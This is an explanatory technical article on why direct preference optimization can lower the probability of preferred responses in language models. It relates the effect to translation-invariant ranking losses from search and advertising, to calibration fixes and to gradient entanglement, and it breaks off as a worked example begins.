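# Why ranking losses can lower the probability of preferred responses in language models

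## Preference tuning and the falling probability of preferred responses

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, people or another model judge which answer in each pair is better, and training adjusts the model to favour the better one. The best-known way to do this without reinforcement learning is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and open models such as Olmo 3 still use it.

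In 2024 several research groups reported that the probability of the preferred response fell during DPO training, even though their models were learning to rank it above the rejected one, as intended. Whether that matters depends on what a response's probability measures and on what the DPO loss rewards.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its place:

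$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

People usually work with the natural logarithm of this number, the log-probability, because it turns the product into a sum. Log-probability is measured in nats. Long responses have minuscule probabilities even when each token is quite likely. If each of 200 tokens has probability one half, the response has a log-probability of about −139 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

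Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference tuning. It minimizes $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ on example responses, which raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The loss contains no information about bad responses, and their probability can rise too. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The log-probability of incorrect solutions rose along with that of correct ones and ended up close to it. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, saw the same joint rise on two general instruction-following datasets.

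Preference tuning adds rejected responses to the training data. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Both responses may come from the model being trained (on-policy data) or from another source (off-policy data).

### Deriving the DPO loss

To turn judgements into a loss, one needs an assumption about how raters choose. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

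$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If one response's reward is higher by one, the rater picks it about 73% of the time.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to such judgements and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum with a single loss. The derivation takes four steps, and Lambert writes out the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training.

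It starts from the goal of the older method. The trained model $\pi$ should produce responses with high reward without drifting far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which tuning starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

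This problem has an exact solution, and finding it is the second step. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the two terms merge into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad w(y\mid x)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $w$ were a probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, and it would be smallest when $\pi$ equalled $w$. But $w$ does not sum to one over all responses. So one divides it by its sum $Z(x)=\sum_y w(y\mid x)$, known as the partition function. This shifts the objective by an amount that does not depend on $\pi$, and the best model is therefore

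$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Third, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

This expresses the reward in terms of the optimal model, but the expression still contains $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, with too many terms to compute.

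The last step removes it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preference gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y^+)-\beta\,\Delta(y^-)\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

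Here $\Delta(y)$ is the distance, in nats, by which the log-probability of a response has moved from its value under the reference model.

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. When training begins, the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The loss then falls as the implicit reward of the preferred response increases relative to that of the rejected one.

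Rafailov and colleagues gave a formula for their method's gradient in which two parts act on the same parameters. They labelled one part as increasing the likelihood of the preferred response and the other as decreasing the likelihood of the rejected one. These are the effects one would naturally expect from the method, but the labels describe what each part would do alone.

### The first reports, and a definition

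Later papers usually credit *Smaug*, by Arka Pal and colleagues (February 2024), with the first report of this effect. Three more reports followed in April. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened. Pang and colleagues found that plain DPO lowered the log-probability of correct mathematics solutions, especially if they had first fine-tuned the model on those same solutions.

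Tajwar and colleagues found mixed results. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. On the UltraFeedback dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, consistent with the textbook account. The fall is therefore common under DPO but not inevitable, and any explanation must also account for the runs where it doesn't occur.

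Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon the name that stuck, likelihood displacement. On their definition it has occurred if training has reduced the preference loss and yet

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal D}\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)\;<\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal D}\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)$$

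where $\mathcal D$ is the set of training pairs. The definition concerns an average, so some preferred responses may well rise in a run that counts as displacement. The rejected response does not appear in the inequality at all, although in practice it usually falls too, and further. Other names are in circulation. *Absolute drift* is the term in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), and *probability displacement* the one in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which cites eleven earlier papers on the subject.

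The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so any probability the preferred response loses must go to other responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that can give only three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contain a single preference, for B over A. Suppose training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2. The model now correctly ranks B above A, but the probability of C has risen from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the data contained no information about C.

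Razin and colleagues sort displacement into two kinds by the quality of the responses that gain probability. They call it benign if those responses are as preferable as the preferred response, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

Some of their smallest experiments show both kinds, and the size of the fall is evidently a poor guide to the harm it does. They trained Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When the model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that gained notably were variants such as lowercase "yes", so the fall did almost no harm. When the model learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell less, from 0.98 to 0.39, but "No" and "Never" were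 among the tokens that gained.

### Reading the training curves

Papers on the subject nearly always plot three quantities against training time: the log-probability of the preferred response, the log-probability of the rejected response, and the margin, which is the first minus the second. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives figures for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained with DPO on 100 pairs from a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

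| Passes over the data | Preferred (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first row and the last, the log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 61 nats. The margin still grows elevenfold because the log-probability of the rejected responses falls by 178 nats, so anyone who watched only the margin would think the run a success. A thousand passes is much longer than a practical run, so the figures exaggerate the size of the effect, but the 2024 papers reported the same pattern.

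Two differences in convention can confuse readers comparing papers. The margin in this table is the raw difference, whereas many papers first subtract the reference model's margin. For a fixed set of pairs, this shifts the whole curve up or down by a constant. Many papers also plot implicit rewards instead of log-probabilities. Those curves start at zero, and the factor $\beta$ shrinks them. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, an implicit reward of −2 for the preferred response means that its log-probability has fallen by 20 nats.

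A drop of 20 nats looks small per token but large for the whole response. If it is spread evenly over a response of 200 tokens, each token loses 0.1 nat. Since $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.90, each token's probability falls by roughly 10%, for example from 60% to 54%. These factors multiply across the response, and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million, so the model becomes about 485 million times less likely to produce that exact text. This sounds worse than it is, because a log-probability of −247 is about one chance in 10¹⁰⁷, and the model was never going to produce that exact text anyway. The curve doesn't show whether the model now says much the same thing in other words.

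The even spread is also a simplification. Im and colleagues measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens moved by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. A loss that size makes the token about 22,000 times less likely at its position and accounts for half of a 20-nat fall across the response. A drop in the preferred curve may therefore reflect a few sharp changes of wording in a response that otherwise changed little. The curve also doesn't show whether those few tokens carried the meaning.

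Researchers have offered four main, overlapping explanations for why the probability of preferred responses falls. One is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it stays the same when both fall by the same amount (translation invariance). Another is that the fall comes from the negative gradient, the part of each update that lowers the probability of the rejected response and, through shared parameters, lowers that of the preferred response too. A third explanation focuses on the data, and is that the fall is worst when the two responses in a pair are too similar for the model to separate cleanly. The fourth is that the fall is to be expected from the mathematics of DPO, particularly after SFT on the preferred responses, and is mostly harmless.

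## A ranking loss leaves the absolute level open

The simplest explanation for the fall comes from the formula for the DPO loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so a model can separate preferred responses from rejected ones perfectly well while the probability of both collapses. On this view, the fall hardly needs a special cause, because nothing in the training objective prevents both probabilities from falling.

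Engineers who build search engines and advertising systems ran into the same problem well before DPO existed. Unlike language-model researchers, they could check a model's scores against an outside quantity, how often people click.

### How search engines learned to rank

Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that trains models to order items, such as web pages for a search query. The model takes a query and a document and outputs a score $s_i$, and the search engine sorts the documents by score. Each document in the training data has a grade $g_i$, which may be a human rating, often on a scale from 0 to 4, or a record of a click (1) or no click (0).

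Researchers usually judge the result by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each document contributes $2^{g_i}-1$ divided by a discount that grows with its position in the list. The total is divided by the highest total any ordering could reach, so a perfect ordering has an NDCG of 1. NDCG@10 counts only the top ten positions. The scores are used only to sort the documents, so adding 1,000 to every score for a query leaves NDCG unchanged.

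The most direct way to train such a model is a pointwise loss, which compares each document's score with its own grade. For clicks the usual choice is

$$\ell_{\text{point}}=-\sum_i\big[g_i\ln\sigma(s_i)+(1-g_i)\ln(1-\sigma(s_i))\big]$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(s_i)$ equals the true probability of a click, so each score is meaningful on its own. For example, a score of zero means a 50% chance of a click.

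Liu (2009), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, explained why researchers had come to regard the pointwise approach as second best. Queries with many documents dominate the total loss, and the loss ignores position, so training may focus on documents too far down the list for any user to reach. A pointwise loss can also be large when the ranking is perfect. In Liu's example, four documents have grades 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a model predicts 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every prediction is too low by one, but the order is correct.

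Pairwise losses ignore errors of that kind. The best known is RankNet, which Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, developed at Microsoft. When the training data say for certain which document in each pair is better, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{RankNet}}=-\sum_{g_i>g_j}\ln\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

Burges and colleagues deliberately used differences between outputs. Adding the same offset to both outputs in a pair doesn't change their ranking, and they wanted to spare the model unnecessary learning. They also noted a connection with the Bradley–Terry model, in which $N e^{s_i}$ could stand for the underlying probability of item $i$. The factor $N$ is the same for all items, and the pairwise loss does not determine it.

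Listwise losses treat all the documents for a query together. *Learning to Rank*, a 2007 paper by Zhe Cao and colleagues, introduced ListNet on the grounds that ranking is a task about lists, which pairwise methods ignore. In full, ListNet compares two probability distributions over every possible ordering, and the number of orderings explodes as the list grows. People therefore mostly use a simplified version, known as the softmax loss, which considers only which document comes first:

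$$\ell_{\text{softmax}}=-\sum_i g_i\ln\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

ListMLE, from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, gets round the explosion differently. It computes the probability of just one ordering, the correct one. If $s_{(i)}$ is the score of the document that belongs in place $i$ of a list of $n$ documents, then

$$\ell_{\text{ListMLE}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{e^{s_{(i)}}}{\sum_{k=i}^{n}e^{s_{(k)}}}$$

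Each fraction is the probability of picking the right document for the next place from those left. For a list of two documents, one relevant and one not, both listwise formulas reduce to RankNet.

The newer losses did rank better. Liu compared seven algorithms on seven datasets and counted how often each one beat another, out of a possible 42 wins. On NDCG@10, pointwise linear regression had 4 wins, the three pairwise methods had between 18 and 22, and the three listwise methods had between 22 and 33, with ListNet winning the most. Liu called these results preliminary because almost every method could still be improved, but the pointwise method was far behind on every measure.

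### What the field gave up

Researchers call a loss translation-invariant if it stays the same when one constant $w$ is added to every score being compared. The proof for RankNet takes one line:

$$(s_i+w)-(s_j+w)=s_i-s_j$$

For the softmax loss, the constant comes out of the numerator and the denominator as a common factor and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+w}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+w}}=\frac{e^{w}e^{s_i}}{e^{w}\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

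The same cancellation happens in every factor of ListMLE. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021) set out the property formally in *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* because it affected their work on training one ranking model from another's scores. If the first model scores two documents 10000.001 and 10000.0, the order may be correct, but the second model can hardly distinguish the two.

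The constant can also differ from one query to the next, since these losses never compare documents across queries. A document that scores 5 for one query may be a worse match than a document that scores 2 for another.

The absolute level of a ranker's scores matters little in web search, but it matters in advertising, where the price an advertiser pays depends on the predicted probability of a click. A model that ranks advertisements correctly but predicts a click rate close to 99% for all of them is useless for setting prices. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, called a ranker scale calibrated if some fixed increasing function $f$ turns its scores into the expected grades. A translation-invariant loss cannot guarantee this. If the scores $s_i$ minimize the loss and $f(s_i)$ equals the expected grade, then the shifted scores $s_i+w$ also minimize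 the loss, but $f(s_i+w)$ does not equal the expected grade for any nonzero $w$. For this reason, advertising systems had mostly stayed with pointwise losses and accepted the poorer ranking.

### Scores that drift

Yan and colleagues also found that the level of the scores keeps changing during training. They trained neural networks on Istella, a public dataset of search queries, for 100,000 steps and plotted the average score. The plot's axis is in units of 10 for RankNet, 1,000 for the softmax loss, and 10,000 for a listwise loss that approximates NDCG. As predictions of the grades, which run from 0 to 4, the softmax model's scores had a mean squared error of about 17 million, or a typical error of about 4,100. The pointwise model's mean squared error was only 0.12, but the softmax model ranked better, with an NDCG@10 of 0.698 against 0.679.

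Yan and colleagues explain that gradient descent on the whole dataset would come to rest at an optimum, but training in practice uses small random batches, and each batch moves the network's weights a little even near the optimum. If a movement changes the gaps between scores, the loss goes up and later updates correct it, but a movement that shifts all the scores together leaves the loss unchanged, so these shifts go uncorrected and can accumulate. The paper states as a proposition that the scores diverge without limit, but its proof shows only that unlimited drift does not raise the loss and that one should usually expect some drift in a nonlinear network.

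Drift in the absolute level of scores caused problems in Google's search advertising system, which trains continuously on new clicks. After five months of data, a model with the softmax loss predicted an average click rate 99.6% below that of the existing pointwise model. Its ranking was also worse, with a 1.8% drop in AUC, a standard measure of ranking quality. The company considers a 0.5% gain in AUC very significant. Correcting the scores afterwards restored the average click rate but not the ranking. Leaving the level open is harmless in theory, but after long training the scores can grow so large that the gaps between them are lost.

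### Ways to fix the level

Yan and colleagues tried three anchors. The simplest adds the two kinds of loss together:

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{rank}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{point}},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

In another version the network has two outputs, one for each loss, and only the pointwise output is used once training is over. The most elegant of the three adds a virtual candidate to every list. This is an imaginary document whose score is fixed at 0 and whose grade $g_0$ the engineer chooses. The softmax loss becomes

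$$-\sum_i g_i\ln\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}\;-\;g_0\ln\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the 1 is $e^0$, the virtual candidate's own term. Adding a constant to the real scores now changes their distance from the fixed zero, and so it changes the loss. At the minimum $e^{s_i}=g_i/g_0$, which ties each score to its own grade.

On Istella, with grades reduced to relevant or not, adding the virtual candidate to the softmax loss left NDCG@10 at 0.698, compared with 0.638 for the pointwise loss. It reduced LogLoss, the average of the pointwise click loss above, from 2.52 to 0.065, close to the pointwise model's 0.060. The combined loss had an NDCG@10 of 0.686. Google nonetheless deployed it, after it improved AUC by 0.9% over the pointwise model and left the average predicted click rate unchanged. The group also tried penalizing large network weights, a standard way to keep numbers small,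 but this alone did not calibrate the scores and could hurt the ranking.

A year later, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) compared the options on three public datasets in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*. They used the same small neural network throughout and treated every grade above zero as relevant. They picked the best pointwise model by LogLoss and the best model of every other kind by NDCG@10. "Rescaled" in the table means that they applied Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from scores to probabilities after training.

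| Loss | Web30K NDCG@10 | Web30K LogLoss | Yahoo NDCG@10 | Yahoo LogLoss | Istella NDCG@10 | Istella LogLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.4626 | 0.60 | 0.6852 | 0.43 | 0.6560 | 0.061 |
| Softmax | 0.4578 | 23.77 | 0.6993 | 16.00 | 0.6839 | 60.59 |
| Softmax, rescaled | 0.4578 | 0.61 | 0.6993 | 0.50 | 0.6839 | 0.063 |
| Pointwise + softmax | 0.4665 | 0.62 | 0.7008 | 0.46 | 0.6861 | 0.064 |
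| Pointwise + compatible listwise | 0.4680 | 0.60 | 0.7050 | 0.42 | 0.6900 | 0.063 |

Predicting 50% for every document would give a LogLoss of 0.69, far better than the softmax model's 23.77. Because about half the documents in Web30K count as relevant, shifting all the scores up or down by just under 50 would be enough to produce a loss that large. The softmax model also ranked slightly worse than the pointwise model on Web30K, though it ranked better on Yahoo and Istella. The last two rows are the most relevant to preference tuning because the combined losses fixed the level without reducing ranking quality. Both ranked better than the softmax loss alone on all three datasets.

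### Why the combined losses pull apart

The last row uses a loss that Bai and colleagues designed after noticing a flaw in the simple sum. Let $P_i$ be the true probability of a click on document $i$. The two parts of the sum are at their lowest for different scores:

$$\text{pointwise: } s_i=\ln P_i-\ln(1-P_i)\qquad\qquad \text{softmax: } s_i=\ln P_i+\text{constant}$$

The constant can take any value but must be the same for every document, so it cannot offset the term $\ln(1-P_i)$, which differs between documents. For two documents with click probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the pointwise loss is lowest when their scores are 2.77 apart, and the softmax loss when they are 1.39 apart. Training on the sum of the losses therefore leads to a compromise that minimizes neither. The conflict nearly vanishes when clicks are rare, because $\ln(1-P_i)$ is then close to zero. For probabilities of 0.04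 and 0.01, the best gap is 1.42 under the pointwise loss and 1.39 under the softmax loss.

Their remedy replaces $e^{s_i}$ in the softmax formula with $\sigma(s_i)$. The listwise part is then lowest when each document's share $\sigma(s_i)/\sum_j\sigma(s_j)$ equals $P_i/\sum_j P_j$. This holds when $\sigma(s_i)=P_i$, which is the pointwise optimum, so one set of scores minimizes both parts. In a test on YouTube search, the simple sum improved ranking but made click predictions clearly worse. The compatible version improved ranking by about as much, with a mixed but much milder effect on click predictions. YouTube put it into production after a live experiment in which clicks from search rose by 0.66%.

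A pairwise loss like RankNet doesn't create the same conflict if clicks are independent, so a pointwise anchor can in principle fix the level of the scores without disturbing the gaps between them. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a proof that the conflict does arise, but the proof fails because it assumes that $\sigma(s_1-s_2)$ settles at the probability that the first item gets a click and the second doesn't. The pairwise loss skips pairs in which both items or neither got a click, so that probability has to be divided by the probability that exactly one item gets a click. With click probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first item alone gets a click 64% of the time and the second alone 4% of the time. The result is 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, which puts the scores 2.77 apart, the same gap as under the pointwise loss. The same algebra works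 for any two click probabilities.

### Calibrated ranking in 2025 and 2026

Industrial systems still face this problem. The recommendation system in *OneRank* (2026) is trained with a pointwise loss as well as a listwise one because industrial systems need calibrated probabilities. LinkedIn instead corrects its ranking scores with an extra layer after training, according to *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026). Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also correct scores after training in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*. Their method, which the Chinese platform Kuaishou now uses for video search, can learn almost any increasing function from old scores to new ones, and a different function for each kind of item and user.

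The best evidence on which approach works better comes from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. In *MLPlatt*, Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026) trained a ranker on 200 million search listings and then a small second network that turns its scores into click probabilities. The second network also receives information about the search, such as the phrase and the user's device, but nothing about the individual items. A penalty keeps its output rising with the score, so it did not change the order of any listing they checked. The average gap between predicted and actual click rates, measured separately for each type of device, was 0.002. The gap was 0.028 with a single Platt curve for all searches, as one would expect if the missing constant varies from search to search. The compatible loss from YouTube had gaps of 0.038 to 0.039 and a slightly lower NDCG, but it was better at telling clicked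 items from unclicked ones across all searches. Bajger and colleagues were testing their own method on their own company's data.

### DPO as RankNet

DPO fits into this history with no approximation at all. Treat the prompt as the query and the two responses as documents, and let each response's score be its implicit reward, $s^+=\beta\Delta(y^+)$ and $s^-=\beta\Delta(y^-)$. The RankNet loss for the pair is then

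$$-\ln\sigma(s^+-s^-)=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^+)-\beta\Delta(y^-)\big)=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}$$

The derivation of DPO depends on translation invariance, which removes the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the last step. That term varies by prompt, like the constant that a search ranker leaves undetermined for each query. Researchers have since applied pointwise and listwise losses to language models too, but DPO and most related methods use pairwise losses.

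A small example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4, the rejected response 0.4, and all other responses together 0.2. Here are two possible results of training:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Change in preferred (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
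| Outcome A | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.2 | +0.60 | −1.70 | 0.585 |
| Outcome B | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | −2.30 | −4.61 | 0.585 |

In both outcomes the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same. Subtracting 2.90 nats from both log-probabilities in outcome A gives outcome B. A developer would hope for outcome A. In outcome B, the model gives something other than either response 96% of the time.

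### Where the comparison with search breaks down

A search ranker's scores are unconstrained, so an engineer can subtract 2.90 from all of them without changing the page of results users see. A language model's probabilities have to sum to one, so the same shift changes what the model writes. The shift is also hard to correct afterwards in the way LinkedIn and Allegro do, because a language model writes by sampling from the affected probabilities.

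If the training data compared every possible response with every other, the gaps between them and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would together determine every probability. In the example, one more comparison that fixed the ratio between the preferred response and "all others" would rule out either A or B. The level is open because preference data compare two responses per prompt and leave out the rest. In practice, some responses are nearly always left out, because a prompt has far too many possible responses to compare them all.

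This view can't explain the direction of the change, because a level that the loss leaves open could just as well rise. In ranking systems it sometimes does. The click rates predicted by Google's advertising model drifted down to near zero, but the softmax model that Bai, Jagerman and colleagues trained on Istella predicted rates that were far too high. Only 3.7% of the documents in that dataset are relevant, but the average gap between the model's predicted and actual rates was 0.96, which is possible only if it gave nearly every document a probability close to 1. Under DPO, the probability of the preferred response sometimes rises, as it did for Tajwar and colleagues on UltraFeedback, but reports of falls are far more common.

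The constraint that probabilities sum to one doesn't explain why real preferred responses become less likely. With the ratio fixed at ten, it keeps the preferred response in the example from going above 0.909 but lets it fall arbitrarily close to zero. Real responses are too far below such a limit for it to matter. A response with a log-probability of −247 nats could rise a very long way before reaching it.

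In a simple enough model, gradient descent on the DPO loss always raises the probability of the preferred response. Suppose the model stored one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of response in the example and computed their probabilities with a softmax. The gradient would push the preferred response's number up and the rejected one's down by equal amounts, and leave the third alone. When the ratio of preferred to rejected reached ten, the probabilities would be 0.795, 0.079 and 0.126. A real language model instead computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so an update meant for one response also affects the others.

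## The push against the rejected response drags the preferred one down

The DPO loss allows the preferred response to become less likely. On the second view, the drop is caused by the negative gradient, the part of the update that lowers the probability of the rejected response. The two responses answer the same prompt, often in similar words, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

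### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when the push against the rejected response outweighs the push for the preferred one. They call the interaction between the two pushes gradient entanglement.

The gradient of a response's log-probability is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that log-probability fastest. Let $g^+$ be the gradient for the preferred response and $g^-$ the gradient for the rejected one. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

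$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta c\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad c=\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^-)-\beta\Delta(y^+)\big)$$

The factor $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the loss gradient, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by $C(g^+-g^-)$, where $C=\eta\beta c$. If the step is small, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). This gives

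$$\text{change in }\log\pi(y^+\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\text{change in }\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

In the first line, $\|g^+\|^2$ is the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. It is the intended effect of the update and is always positive. The inner product is the part that the push against the rejected response takes away, and it is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a change in the margin of $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. The margin can grow in three ways:

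| Inner product of the two gradients | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than $\|g^+\|^2$, smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than $\|g^-\|^2$, smaller than $\|g^+\|^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one, the inner product is 5, and $C$ is 1. The preferred log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both responses become less likely, even though the margin grows by 3. If the inner product were 3, the preferred log-probability would rise by 1 and the rejected one would fall by 6, as a developer would want.

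Even when the two gradients are similar, the preferred response becomes less likely only if the rejected response's gradient is longer. Otherwise, their inner product can't exceed the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient often is longer. A likely reason is that unlikely tokens tend to have large gradients. A token with a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, so its gradient is close to zero, while a token with a probability of 0.01 has plenty of room. If this is the reason, DPO would make the problem worse during training, because it keeps making the rejected response less likely.

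A possible remedy is to weight the preferred part of the update more heavily than the rejected part. In the example, the formulas show that weighting it between 1.25 and 1.8 times as heavily would raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. Some later losses aim for such a range.

### Which tokens cause the overlap

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell, and those of the rejected summaries fell further. Under losses with an extra term for the preferred response, its log-probability rose, which fits the formula because such a term adds weight to $g^+$. They also show a run in which both log-probabilities rose. This is a problem in safety training, where the goal may be to make the rejected response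 rarer, because a growing margin doesn't guarantee that the rejected response's probability falls.

To find out which tokens were responsible, they trained GPT-2 small to label tweets as positive or negative. The preferred response gave the right label and the rejected response the wrong one. They used three datasets that differed only in the words after the label. In the first, each response was just the label, "Positive" or "Negative". The second added "sentiment" after the label, and the third added "sentiment based on my judgement".

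The preferred response became more likely only in the single-word dataset. Its probability fell with the short ending and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, soon turned negative for single words but was positive for the other two datasets and higher for the longer ending. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token in a fourth dataset, with shared words on both sides of the label. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words had a similarity close to 1. The label therefore behaved as intended, and the words that both responses shared lowered the preferred response's probability.

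For the datasets with endings, the probability of the preferred response fell even though the measured inner product never crossed the formula's threshold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The formula also covers only one pair, while training combines the gradients of many. The experiment is good evidence that overlapping gradients come with larger falls, but the threshold didn't predict when the falls would occur.

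### The squeezing effect

Entanglement concerns two responses, but lowering the probability of one token also changes the probability of every other token at that position. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) studied which tokens gain the lost probability.

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total to get probabilities. A unit push against token $y$ lowers its logit by $1-\pi_y$ and raises the logit of every other token $j$ by $\pi_j$. The other tokens that were already likely therefore get the biggest boost.

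Take a vocabulary of four tokens with independent logits, so that training can change each one separately:

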